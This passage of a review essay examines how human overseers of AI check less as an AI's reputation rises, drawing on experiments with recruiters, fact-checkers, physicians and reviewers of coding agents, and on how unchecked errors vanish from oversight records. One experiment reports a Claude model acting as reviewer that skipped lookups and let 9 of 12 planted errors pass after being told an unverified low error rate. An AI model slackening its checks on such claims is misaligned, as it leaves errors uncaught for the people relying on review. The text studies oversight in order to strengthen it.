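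The guarantee fails when there are three or more possible truths. In an example by Chen and his co-authors, a treatment helps severely ill patients a lot, helps mildly ill patients a little, and harms a third group. An AI identifies the severely ill perfectly. The doctor treats them and stops testing everyone else, because the tests are no longer worth their cost. Some patients who would have benefited a little therefore go untreated, and the average benefit from treatment decisions falls by about 18%, even though the AI was never wrong. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which models workers who choose how much to delegate, also finds that a more capable AI does not necessarily improve their work.

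*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error grows with the time spent looking. Let q be the AI's error rate, κ the average time needed to find an error that is there, and q† the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time. A worker who knows q should look for κ × ln(q/q†) minutes. Under this rule, a better AI makes the work faster but leaves the share of outputs with an undetected error at q†, until the AI is so good that the worker stops checking.

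So the three models differ on whether a better AI leads to more errors when its reviewer knows how good it is. In both Dell'Acqua's and Lijo's models, errors increase when the reviewer thinks the AI is better than it is.

### Adding an inflated reputation

In Dell'Acqua's model with C = 0.2, if the AI's true precision is 2 but its reputation leads the reviewer to believe it is 3, the reviewer checks only scores between 1/3 and 2/3, the range that would be right for the better AI. Of the suitable candidates, (1/3)² = 11.1% score below this range and are wrongly rejected, while 1 − (2/3)² = 55.6% score above it and are rightly accepted. By symmetry, 11.1% of unsuitable candidates are wrongly accepted and 55.6% are rightly rejected.

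| | Cases left unchecked | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| True precision 2, believed 2 | 40% | 4.0% |
| True precision 2, believed 3 | 67% | 11.1% |

This is also a calculation from the model, not an experimental result. The reviewer expects an error rate of 3.7% and gets three times that. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a check as a loss of 0.2, the inflated reputation raises the reviewer's average loss per case only from 0.16 to 0.18, because fewer checks offset most of the loss from the extra errors. Someone who bears the loss from checks but not from errors would be better off with the inflated reputation.

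The reviewer would also have trouble discovering their mistake, because they check the cases where it is hardest to detect. In those cases, the AI's score points the wrong way 42% of the time, when the reviewer would expect 34%. Telling these rates apart reliably would take about 300 checks. Among the cases they let through unchecked, 17% are wrong when they would expect 5%, and about 50 random checks would probably be enough to show the difference. But a reviewer who follows the model never makes those checks, so their expectation sustains itself.

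An undeserved bad reputation reduces errors. If the true precision is 3 and the reviewer believes it is 2, they leave about 50% of cases unchecked instead of 74%, and errors fall from 3.7% to 0.8%. Dell'Acqua proves this more generally, but the proof assumes that checks always give the right answer. Recruiters who were less accurate than the AI, which was 85% accurate, could have made worse decisions by being more suspicious of it.

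### What recruiters were responding to

Dell'Acqua told the recruiters how accurate their AIs really were, so the AIs' reputations weren't inflated. It was reasonable to treat an AI that was right 85% of the time differently from one that was right 75% of the time. The experiment is therefore evidence that people put in less effort when they believe an AI is more competent. It doesn't show that they do so in response to an irrelevant cue, as the sergeants did with rank.

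Even the effect of stated accuracy is uncertain, because the two groups' instructions also differed in how much they praised the AI. Recruiters with the 85% AI read that it had been performing "very well" and had made "a few mistakes", and that the consultants running the task had been "very pleased" with the candidates. For the 75% AI, the wording was "well", "some mistakes" and "pleased". Collins suspects that the praise mattered more than the percentages. If so, the results would be closer to a status effect, since the wording would have influenced people beyond the information it carried.

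The recommendations also differed. In the eight practice applications with feedback, the stronger AI would have made about one mistake on average and the weaker one about two, which is too small a difference to learn much from. But recruiters then saw 32 more recommendations, and recruiters with the weaker AI probably saw more that looked wrong. They may have slowed down because of what they saw rather than what they had been told.

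Collins proposes separating these explanations by giving the better AI the weaker one's description. Lijo ran a test of this kind with a Claude model, instead of people, as the reviewer. The model reviewed 40 financial briefs, each containing nine figures, and could look up each figure in company filings. Thirty percent of the briefs contained a planted error. When told the true error rate, the model made at least one lookup for every brief and let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, checked nothing in 29 of the 40, and let through 9 of the 12 planted errors.

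All of the harm came from reduced checking. Whenever the reviewer looked up a figure that exposed an error, it corrected the error. Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

Lijo included the cost of each lookup and each missed error in the instructions. At those costs, a full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. The reviewer mostly did this calculation and acted on the result. People seldom know the costs this exactly, so they may react less strongly to a false accuracy rate, or react to other things entirely.

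### How much effort AI predictions displace

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measured effort more directly in a larger experiment. Members of the public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and in some conditions they saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of statements rated at 70% were true.

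Seeing the estimate reduced effort moderately, by 8% to 11% depending on the measure. Average time per statement fell from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds. People clicked on the search link for 37% of statements instead of 42%, and reported using an outside source for 63% instead of 69%. These measures of searching and source use are closer to verification than anything in the recruiter experiment.

Time fell mainly when the AI was confident. The reduction was 7.0 seconds when the AI gave a statement more than a 75% chance of being true and 4.4 seconds when it gave less than a 25% chance. For estimates in between, the reduction was only about one second, which could be due to chance. The pattern cannot be explained by the AI being more confident about easier statements, because the researchers compared statements with similar AI estimates, which some participants saw and others did not.

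Agarwal and colleagues describe their effect as smaller than Dell'Acqua's, which they put at nearly 40%. That figure compares recruiters who had the 85% AI with those who had the 75% AI, whereas Agarwal and colleagues compared having an AI with having none. By that comparison, the 85% AI reduced the time Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent by about 7%, which is close to Agarwal and colleagues' result but not statistically significant.

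The researchers estimate that the lost effort lowered the chance that participants' own judgement would have been right by only 0.1 percentage points overall, but by 2.7 points for statements that the AI rated as probably false. Accuracy rose from 68.9% without the AI's information to 72.3% with it.

More precise AI information also tended to improve decisions, contrary to Dell'Acqua's headline finding. The researchers used participants' responses to predict how often people would be right with a better model. GPT-4o, the AI in the experiment, was right 73% of the time on its own, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol is right 86% of the time, a gap similar to the one between the recruiters' two AIs. They predict that people who see the model's estimates would be right 74% of the time with GPT-4o and 83% with the newer model. The prediction assumes that people would respond to an estimate in the same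 way whichever model it came from. If a model's famous name made people search less, the prediction would be too optimistic.

Like the recruiters with the 85% AI, the fact-checkers lost accuracy by overruling an AI that was more often right than they were. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information. Correcting that bias would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's estimate would have added only 0.1. In terms of expectation states theory, the fact-checkers had a roughly accurate expectation of the AI but too high an expectation of themselves, which kept them from deferring when they should have.

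Interviews suggest that people adjust their effort deliberately. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they checked more or less depending on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One described putting in more effort after an AI cited an article that did not exist. According to research reported in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, employers must pay sharply more to keep people checking consistently as AI errors become rarer, because reviewers spend more of their time on outputs that turn out to be right. The bonus Dell'Acqua offered recruiters was worth at most about 60 cents for each of the 32 scored applications, and he suggests stronger incentives might have kept them more attentive.

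None of these studies directly replicates the recruiter experiment. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* still cites it as a 2022 working paper and calls its results "clear and striking". That description fits the difference in time but not the difference in accuracy. Collins, too, expects the effect on time and effort to hold up better than the effect on accuracy.

A replication should also vary the feedback, which Agarwal and colleagues gave after every statement and Dell'Acqua stopped after the twelfth application.

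## Advisers that were always wrong, with and without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments that tested whether people need feedback to recognise a bad adviser. The advisers were right every time, half the time or never, and only some participants learned the correct answer after each decision.

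### The four experiments

Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its ten-day size on day 5 or on day 9. Participants then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

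The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The share of participants who switched to its answer therefore measures deference, and equals 1 − P(s) in the notation of the standardized experiment.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
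| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first experiment had 123 undergraduates and the second had 128. In both, participants had been very unsure about the fifth question, which helps explain why so many switched.

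The third experiment is the best test, because the researchers randomly decided which of its 420 undergraduates got feedback. This time the fifth question was the one each participant had been most confidently right about, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so everyone who switched was over-relying on it. With feedback, 67% followed an adviser that had been right four times and 21% followed one that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The gap without feedback could easily be chance (p = 0.35), so people did not clearly prefer the bad adviser, but they had not learned to avoid it either.

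Deferring without feedback may have been reasonable. Participants were wrong on 45% of the questions they had answered with at least 90% confidence, and a chatbot not instructed to mislead them would probably have done better. But when there are only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because you can choose the opposite. Participants who had just seen it fail four times had good reason to keep their own answer to the fifth question. In the first experiment, 61% of them still switched, although they rated the adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

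Some participants without feedback seem to have noticed that something was wrong. In the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them during the first four conversations, they accepted 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. Yet those who had resisted false answers were no more resistant in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

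Real overseers have some information that these participants lacked. Earlier studies found that people can sometimes judge an adviser without feedback, for instance by noticing if it confidently agrees with things they already know. Jones and colleagues prevented this by choosing questions so that participants were wrong about half of them and the adviser disagreed on half. The method is also fallible. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Lu and Yin found that people with little feedback adopt rules of thumb that can lead to both over-reliance and under-reliance.

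The researchers also told participants not to look answers up and excluded the 25 who admitted doing so, which removed the most careful checkers from the sample. The experiments therefore measure reliance among people who had only the adviser's arguments and their own knowledge to go on. Participants earned no more for being right.

### Arguments or expectations?

Participants may have followed the AI because they expected it to be competent or because it argued well. The one-line hints in the third experiment help separate these two explanations. Each hint appeared under the label "The LLM Assistant says" and gave an answer without reasons. Only 17% of participants followed the last hint, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Much of the deference therefore came from the arguments.

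A bad record made participants rely less on both hints and conversations, as long as they got feedback. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that people learned how useful the source was, rather than developing personal trust by talking to it.

In the fourth experiment, 386 adults took part online. Some played the adviser, and all 263 decision-makers got feedback. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them from the start, the decision-makers' final answer matched an AI adviser's 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, the figures were 83% and 50%.

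This gap is weak evidence that people expect more from AI, because nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had. Nearly everyone with an AI adviser guessed correctly, but people with a human adviser guessed no better than chance. Those who mistook a human adviser for an AI followed the advice about as often as those who guessed correctly. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and more often used mathematics or scientific principles. When defending a true answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI.

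In the last conversation, participants followed an AI adviser far more often if it had always been right than if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the difference was six percentage points and could be due to chance. Participants recognised that the human advisers with perfect records had made fewer errors, but did not rate them as more reliable. This resembles one of Foschi's double standards, but a simpler explanation is that people who had to defend a correct answer without understanding it may have argued so badly that their record stopped mattering.

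### What happened to the expectation

Participants relied heavily on the AI adviser from the first conversation. In the first experiment, those who learned that the adviser was always wrong followed it in 56% of disagreements at first and 35% by the fourth conversation. In the second experiment, where participants got no feedback, their reliance did not change consistently. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and "is lost rather than gained".

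That is slightly too strong, because in the third experiment feedback raised reliance on the adviser that was always right from 38% to 67%, a gap of about three standard errors by a rough calculation. Confirmed success can therefore increase reliance when it is not already high, but using the adviser without learning whether it was right did not increase it.

This pattern fits a self-sustaining expectation better than a self-reinforcing one. If each use had strengthened the expectation, participants without feedback should have become steadily more deferential, but their expectation mostly stayed where it started. The expectation could hardly have been self-fulfilling, because the researchers decided in advance which answers the adviser would defend, and the adviser abandoned its position in only 4% of conversations.

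But the experiments show only half of the mechanism, because the researchers withheld the contrary evidence. To show the other half, we need a case in which an overseer checks less because of their own high opinion of the AI.

### How unchecked errors disappear from the record

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and a check catches 80% of the errors in the outputs it covers. The table compares an overseer who checks a random half of the outputs with one who checks a random tenth.

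| | Half checked | A tenth checked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs checked | 500 | 100 |
| Errors among them | 50 | 10 |
| Errors found | 40 | 8 |
| Errors that pass | 60 | 92 |
| Errors found per output produced | 4% | 0.8% |
| Errors found per output checked | 8% | 8% |

An overseer who moves from the first column to the second and counts errors caught per output will see the apparent error rate fall from 4% to 0.8%, although the true rate is still 10%. Dividing the errors caught by the number of checks instead gives 8% in both columns, and dividing that by the 80% catch rate gives the true 10%.

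The illusion can sustain itself through a rule that sounds sensible. Suppose an overseer makes 12.5 checks each month for every error found the month before. An overseer who starts with 500 checks finds 40 errors and makes 500 checks again. One who starts with 100, perhaps because the model is famous, finds 8 errors and makes 100 checks again. Each sees a steady error rate that appears to justify the current amount of checking, so nothing corrects the effect of the model's reputation on the starting number.

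With a slightly less cautious rule, the expectation does reinforce itself. An overseer who makes only 10 checks per error found will go from 500 checks a month to 400, then 320, then 256 on average, and will eventually stop checking even though the AI never improves.

Counting errors per check gives a fair estimate of the AI's error rate only if the overseer chooses outputs at random. If they check the 100 outputs that are quickest to check, and only two of these are wrong, they will find one or two errors and conclude that the AI is wrong at most 2% of the time, while the other 98 errors go unnoticed. Checking only suspicious outputs may be the best way to find errors, but it makes the estimate too high. An overseer can target suspicious outputs and still estimate the error rate by keeping a small random sample separate from the targeted checks.

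The checks must also stay equally thorough. If a tired overseer begins to catch 40% of errors instead of 80%, the rate of errors found per check falls from 8% to 4%, and the AI again seems to have improved. Counting the errors found can't reveal this, because the count leaves out the errors the overseer missed. To detect the drop, the overseer needs outputs whose correctness somebody already knows.

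### When people punish a machine's errors

A large body of research seems to show the opposite problem, that people abandon machines too readily. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with 206 to 1,036 participants each. In three, people used business students' application data to forecast how well the students had done. In the other two, they forecast how American states ranked in numbers of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data.

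In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's forecasts, human forecasts, both or neither, with the true results shown beside any forecasts. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own, would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate in every study. People's average errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about the students and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about the airline passengers.

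Seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it in all four studies. In three of them, the effect was significant even among people who had seen the model outperform the human forecaster. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, while those who had seen the model's forecasts rated it at 2.49. The human forecaster's errors were usually larger than the model's, but seeing them significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one study.

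One explanation is that people expect machines to be flawless. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* calls this a "perfect automation schema", in which any mistake seems to show basic inadequacy. Such an expectation was especially damaging in the forecasting task, where everyone makes errors. Participants repeatedly saw the model miss, and its forecasts of students' rankings were off by about 23 percentile points on average.

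Newer experiments find milder reactions. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool that failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success. Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If the tool kept the same success rate, that chance was worth $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five. Participants therefore reacted too little to additional errors, lowering their bids by 6 cents when the value fell by 20. They also undervalued the tool that failed only once, though some of that caution may have been reasonable because they had to write their own instructions for the tool.

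*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared military cadets with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice from a decision-support system more often than they accepted wrong advice. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effects from two decades of experiments on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21) that depended strongly on context. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, which found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task does not call for personal treatment.

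These results are compatible with heavy reliance on an adviser that is always wrong, because people can lose trust in an adviser only over errors they know about. Dietvorst's participants saw the true result next to every forecast, whereas half of the participants in Jones's third experiment never saw a true result. Before they learned of any errors, people in both sets of experiments tended to trust the machine. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, participants who had seen no forecasts were more confident in the model than in themselves (3.04 against 2.70).

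When Jones's participants did get feedback, errors reduced their reliance on the AI more than their reliance on human advisers. In the fourth experiment, participants whose adviser was right half the time followed the AI in 74% of first disagreements and 55% of last ones, compared with 50% and 45% for human advisers. They still followed the AI no less often than human advisers at the end, because they had followed it much more often at the start.

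The survey in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) is a small illustration of why errors have to be visible. It asked people how encountering a chatbot's fabrications had affected their trust, and 49% reported no change while 31% reported a significant loss. Some of that 31% apparently lost trust only when the survey showed them an example, though the chatbot was no less accurate than before. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

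### Approval of AI agents' work over time

Programmers now review large amounts of work by AI agents, which write code and run commands with little supervision. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the tenth of reviews where reviewers had the least experience to 0.79 in the tenth where they had the most.

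Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who were only updating their opinion of the agents would have approved more but inspected just as closely. But a rational reviewer checks less when an AI improves, as in the models of Dell'Acqua and of Qi and Wang. Comments per review are also a poor measure of inspection. Like errors found per output in the arithmetic above, they can fall because better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on or because the reviewer has stopped looking.

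General leniency is a less likely explanation, because approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. But the agents received updates during the year, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the agents' code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests get faster reviews than people's and less discussion per changed line, although reviews of agents' pull requests have been slowing down. The faster reviews and reduced discussion, too, could reflect either trust or neglect.

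Measuring how often reviewers miss errors requires known errors. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports such a test, in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

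If an agent's real error rate had stayed the same, the rate calculated from a log of rejected commands would still have fallen by more than two thirds. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with. Testers also knew they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in human review looking poor.

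Anthropic reports that ordinary users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users weren't reading the requests. The rejected plans suggest that the same users can be quite critical when a decision seems worth their attention. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), there is little evidence on whether people who review an agent's code carefully are equally careful when it asks for permission to act.

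Experience also changes how people supervise. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users let its agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of the agent's steps to 9%, so experienced users may be replacing routine approval with occasional intervention rather than giving up oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds that manual approval is the default setting, so part of the increase in sessions without it may come from people learning to change the setting.

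Users also don't simply accept what agents give them. *SWE-chat* (2026) analyses real coding sessions and finds that users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts and interrupted the agent at a rate that was stable over time. Because users were reacting to problems they had noticed, these figures are little evidence of whether they catch security flaws in code that appears to work.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI more as they used it, even though they recognised its imperfections. If they could see how its advice turned out, this would be the kind of learning that Jones's participants showed with feedback. Otherwise, it would be evidence that use alone can build trust after all.

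### Feedback as a remedy

In Jones's third experiment, ground-truth feedback reduced over-reliance on the bad adviser from 48% to 21%. But an adviser that is always wrong is unusually easy to detect. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time, an overseer who gets feedback on four randomly chosen answers has a 66% chance of seeing no errors. The overseer would need feedback on 29 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Dell'Acqua's recruiters tried out their AI on only eight practice cases.

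Feedback also has to continue. In the third experiment, participants who had seen the adviser proved right four times in a row were the most likely to give up a correct answer. Their trust was well founded until the fifth conversation. An overseer whose feedback ends after a trial period is in the same position if the developer later updates the model or the organisation gives it a different kind of work.

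Feedback can also make people trust an adviser too little, as when Dietvorst's forecasters saw the model's misses and switched to a worse method. An organisation could reduce this risk by reporting error rates over many cases instead of announcing each failure. Showing overseers their own error rate on the same cases would also help, though many of Dietvorst's participants saw both records and still chose their own forecasts.

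When an organisation finds out late or never whether an AI's outputs were correct, it can plant errors among them and tell overseers afterwards which ones they missed. This gives overseers feedback and measures their catch rate, which the organisation needs to interpret the number of errors found per check. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they are easier to spot, the organisation will overestimate how much its overseers catch, and will again think the AI is reliable when overseers are missing its errors.

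## Raters and physicians who check AI outputs

Several research teams have run experiments similar to the planted-error test. They gave volunteers AI outputs already known to be right or wrong and counted how often the volunteers accepted the wrong ones. These experiments resemble an overseer's job more closely than most experiments on advice do, because participants had to judge the AI's work or the evidence behind it.

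### Fact-checkers with an AI assistant

AI companies pay people to rate the outputs of language models, and use the ratings to train and evaluate the models. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested whether a second AI could help with this work. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot, and specially trained raters determined which were accurate.

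The researchers then built a fact-checking assistant. For each sentence, it searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict as its judgement. They measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that reached that verdict.

The assistant rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average rater working without it. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time and did worse than the raters. The main results come from ten groups of about 70 people who rated those 280 sentences, one group without help and the others with different parts of the assistant's output. The table shows how often three of the groups were correct. The last figure is calculated from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.

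| What raters saw | Correct when the assistant was right | Correct when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and judgement | 86% | about 45% |

Showing raters quotations without a verdict helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and judgement helped more when the assistant was right, but when it was wrong, raters made over a quarter fewer correct ratings than they otherwise would have.

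On sentences that the assistant got wrong, raters were significantly less accurate than unassisted raters if they saw its judgement with quotations and reasoning, its judgement with a confidence score, or all of these together. Raters who saw only the judgement were also less accurate than unassisted raters, but not significantly so. Their drop in accuracy may have been almost as large as the drop for the judgement with a score, which was only just significant (p = 0.042). The results therefore do not show that it is safe to give raters the judgement alone.

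The confidence scores on these sentences were all low, and the screen labelled them as low, but raters in two of the groups still over-relied on the verdicts. Some may have reasoned that a verdict with 60% confidence is still more likely to be right than wrong.

Laziness doesn't easily explain the result, because raters spent longer on each sentence with the assistant than without it, whichever parts they saw. The instructions also told them that the assistant was still learning and could make mistakes, and a warning appeared above its output every time.

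Jain and colleagues also tested a bonus equal to the raters' hourly pay for at least 80% accuracy. Raters without the assistant then did better on the sentences that the assistant got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but those who saw its reasoning and judgement over-relied on it as before. This counts against Dell'Acqua's suggestion that stronger incentives might have kept his recruiters more attentive.

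The accuracy figures combine two kinds of wrong verdict. The assistant could call a false sentence accurate, which would let a mistake pass, or call an accurate sentence false, which would only raise a false alarm.

Whether to show raters the assistant's verdict depends on how often it is right. If the rates in the table held generally, raters would do better with the version with reasoning and judgement than with the quotations alone once the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. Below that, the harm from its errors would outweigh the extra help.

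When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters later, practice had raised unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences from 67.3% to 74.1%. Seeing the quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's judgement and its confidence score, were right only 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than those without help. Because the raters were now more skilled, they had more accuracy to lose by deferring to the AI.

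The researchers also tried dividing the work, keeping the assistant's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise using a majority vote of raters who had seen the quotations. This combination was right about 91.3% of all sentences, although the gain may be smaller on new material because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences. The raters' vote was wrong about 43 of the 280 sentences on which the assistant was less confident. The assistant was wrong about roughly 125 of the other 1,638, which no rater had looked at. Those 125 were about three quarters of the remaining errors, and people who review only the doubtful cases would never see them.

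### Physicians and citations

Many AI systems now look up documents before answering and cite the passages they used, partly so that people can check the answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built one such system, CORA, for dermatology. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Nobody told them which answers were correct.

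The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Chanda and colleagues had no group that reconsidered without CORA, so some of the improvement could have come from reconsidering alone. But in the 44 cases where both the physician and CORA were wrong at first, the physician never ended up with the right answer, so reconsidering seems to have helped little without a correct suggestion.

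The next table covers the cases in which following CORA could change the outcome.

| Physician's view of the cited passages | Changed a wrong answer to CORA's right one | Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When CORA gave a wrong answer, physicians almost always kept their own if they saw no support for CORA's, but usually switched to it if they thought a passage supported it. CORA had also given the other six right answers that physicians abandoned, so deference to CORA cannot explain those changes.

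The difference between 65% and 8% is too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain because it rests on 48 decisions. It is also a correlation, since the researchers did not control which passages looked supportive, and physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer persuasive could have been more inclined both to see support in the passages and to switch. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would show whether supportive passages cause physicians to switch. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only cover the same topic.

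If the citations did cause the switching, the physicians made their mistake while checking the passages, not by skipping the check. The procedure made them read and rate every passage. Some apparently took an answer to be correct because a passage discussed the right disease and the right drug, even though the passage didn't establish that the answer was correct.

Apparent support still did more good than harm, since it accompanied 93 corrections and 15 losses of a right answer. But if the system were less accurate, physicians who followed it would correct fewer mistakes and abandon more right answers.

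### Errors in an explanation

A reviewer can also look for mistakes in the AI's reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to examine one explanation each from a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text. Each explanation led step by step to a verdict on whether some behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some explanations intact and altered others by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail.

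Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and then whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. They reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the intact explanations. Missing steps are harder to find because readers have no sentence to point to, and some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to state.

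Errors that participants missed left their trust in the system about the same. Those who missed an error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7 on average, close to the 3.23 for intact explanations, while those who caught one rated it at 1.99.

The ratings do not show that trust made people miss errors. Participants who already distrusted AI may have been more willing to report a fault, and anyone who had just reported one might have felt inconsistent giving a high rating two questions later. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their findings don't show that agreeing with a verdict causes people to pay less attention.

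The tone of the explanations was assigned at random. Participants reported errors in 47.0% of explanations with neutral wording and 40.5% of those with confident wording such as "definitely" or "it is evident that". These percentages seem to include explanations without errors, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. However, the effect was strongest for missing steps, which were already the hardest errors to find. Trust ratings barely changed with tone, so they would not have revealed the effect on their own.

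People may misjudge which explanations help them check a model's work. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six formats for a model's reasoning on 50 people recruited in university classes. The most popular format, chosen by 26%, set out a plan and then carried it out. With it, participants located 57% of the errors the researchers had inserted and raised false alarms on 19% of correct explanations, compared with 96% and 8% for a plain sequence of steps. The sample was small and each person saw only a few errors, so the exact figures are unreliable, but popularity was clearly a poor guide to which format helped people find errors here.

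### Features of the output and the model's reputation

Explanations, citations, confidence scores and a confident tone can all make an answer seem competent, but they are part of the output. An overseer sees a model's name, size or stated accuracy before reading any output, and none of these experiments varied the AI's reputation. Chanda and colleagues even blinded physicians to the titles of the guidelines and textbooks so that they would judge the passages by their content.

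The experiments therefore cannot isolate an effect of status. Some of these features are also informative, unlike a captain's rank in the rectangles task. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most physician raters found support in at least one passage, and on 65.8% of the others. The fact-checking assistant's accuracy also rose with its confidence, so it is reasonable to give such signs some weight.

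The experiments suggest that a sign of competence can lead overseers to rely on it instead of checking independently, or to think a poor check is sufficient. A famous name might have the same effect, but to show this, researchers would need to record what overseers looked up as well as their final decisions.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people respond when an AI may be giving them false information. All 18 examined reliance, six examined verification, two examined skepticism, and none examined both verification and skepticism.

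Even the count of two may be too high, because none of the outcomes the review lists for those studies is a direct record of whether someone suspected a mistake. For one study, the review lists disagreement with the AI and the accuracy of decisions, which are closer to reliance. For the other, it lists the accuracy of purchase decisions and how deeply people searched, which is closer to verification.

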